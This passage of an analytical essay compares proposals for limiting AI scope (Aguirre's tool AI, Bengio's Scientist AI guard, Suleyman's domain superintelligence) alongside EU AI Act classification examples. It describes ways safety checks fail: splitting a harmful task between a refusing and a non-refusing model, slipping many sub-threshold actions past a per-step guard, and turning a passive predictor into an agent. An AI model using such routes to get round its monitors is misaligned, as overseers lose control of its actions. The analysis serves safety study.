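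Suppose a firm builds a phone interpreter on GPT-Realtime-2 and sells it to hotels for calls with guests. OpenAI still has the duties of a general-purpose model provider, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training content, because selling the model for one job doesn't make it less general. The firm is the provider of a system whose intended purpose, interpreting guests' calls, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the guidelines, training the model further would make the firm a provider of a general-purpose model only if it used more than a third of the original training computation.

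Suppose a hotel changes the instructions so that the product also interviews and scores job applicants. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the hotel would take on the duties of a high-risk provider, even though the model's weights are unchanged. The hotel could not have done this with a model trained only to translate speech. Such a model would presumably also fall outside the general-purpose definition, by analogy with transcription.

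A model that has unlearned everything except medicine is harder to classify. It no longer does a wide range of tasks competently, but training on a few hundred examples might bring some of them back, and the definition is unclear on whether such easily restored abilities count. A legal limit mostly determines who is responsible when a system goes beyond its purpose, and doesn't prevent the system from doing so.

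### The safety case for narrower systems

Some researchers and executives want developers to limit a system's scope because they think a system without limits would be too dangerous, but they disagree about which limit matters.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued for *tool AI* in a 2025 essay. He argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, wide generality and high autonomy, and wants developers to build systems that lack at least one of them. AlphaFold qualifies because it is narrow, and a system that answers questions on any subject could qualify if it is passive enough. Aguirre would enforce this partly by capping training at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 10,000 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, and partly by making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

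The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI* in the same year. It would have one part that forms theories about the world from data and another that uses them to answer questions, with probabilities attached. It could cover every science, so it isn't narrow in subject. Bengio wants to remove agency: the system would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One of its uses would be as a guard on AI agents, blocking any action *x* for which

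P(harm | *x*) > *t*,

where *t* is a limit that people choose.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in November 2025 for superintelligence in particular domains, such as medicine. He reasoned that nobody knows how to keep a system under control indefinitely if it has no limits and keeps improving. His leading example is a Microsoft system that diagnosed about 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20 per cent for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the gap overstates the system's advantage over ordinary practice. The system coordinates general-purpose models such as OpenAI's o3, so its scope is limited by what it is permitted to do rather than by what those models can do.

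The three proposals therefore need different evidence. Suleyman's depends on whether a limit on a general model holds, and the retraining experiments give reason to doubt that it will if outsiders can obtain the weights. If Microsoft keeps the weights private, the limit depends on the instructions and access rights it gives the model. Bengio's proposal depends on whether a system can predict well without becoming an agent. Aguirre's offers developers the most choice, but regulators would have to judge how much intelligence, generality or autonomy is too much.

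**Narrow systems can be dangerous too.** In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a drug discovery company took a program that designs harmless drug molecules and changed it to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others predicted to be more toxic. The program couldn't hold a conversation or make a plan, but a person with a laboratory could have planned and carried out the synthesis. Such a program would count as a tool under Aguirre's test, because the test is aimed mainly at loss of human control. Limiting access to the program would be more useful than making it narrower.

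Systems that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Drexler himself warned that coupled services might behave like an agent. Erik Jones and colleagues demonstrated a simpler problem in 2024 by splitting harmful jobs between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The capable model solved the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and the weaker one did the rest. On requests for code with security flaws, one pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time, though neither model alone succeeded more than 3 per cent.

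A guard that checks one step at a time has the same weakness. Suppose it allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each just under the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of harm on a given day is 1 − 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>, or almost 10 per cent. The guard would need to assess whole plans, and someone would have to make sure it received each plan in full. Bengio and colleagues accept a related worry, that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. They would rely on controls over who can use the system and how. Aguirre's rules could also cover combinations if regulators treated a set of connected tools as one system. That would be easier when all the tools belong to one company than when a user connects services from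 several.

A company that limits its systems may lose customers to one that doesn't, since buyers often prefer systems that act for them, as Branwen argues. Aguirre replies that nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control, so companies and governments share an interest in stopping. He also thinks a cap on computing is enforceable because very few companies make the advanced chips. But the cap would need regular revision. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a model trained at the cap would match one that needs 16 times the cap today.

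Bengio's guard would be easier to adopt, because companies could add it to agents they already sell. It has to predict the consequences of the agents' actions, but it doesn't have to outperform the agents at their jobs. A cautious guard would block some useful actions, and a company under pressure could raise the blocking threshold *t* until the complaints stopped. This is one reason Bengio also supports regulation.

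Suleyman expects domain-specific systems to deliver much of what people want from superintelligence, including better medicine and cheap clean energy. If he is right, a company could accept limits on its systems without giving up its most valuable products. His view is most plausible for work such as protein structure prediction, where specialised systems still have the strongest record. It is less plausible for diagnosis, where doctors' notes, patients' accounts and the research literature are all in ordinary language, and where Microsoft chose general models.
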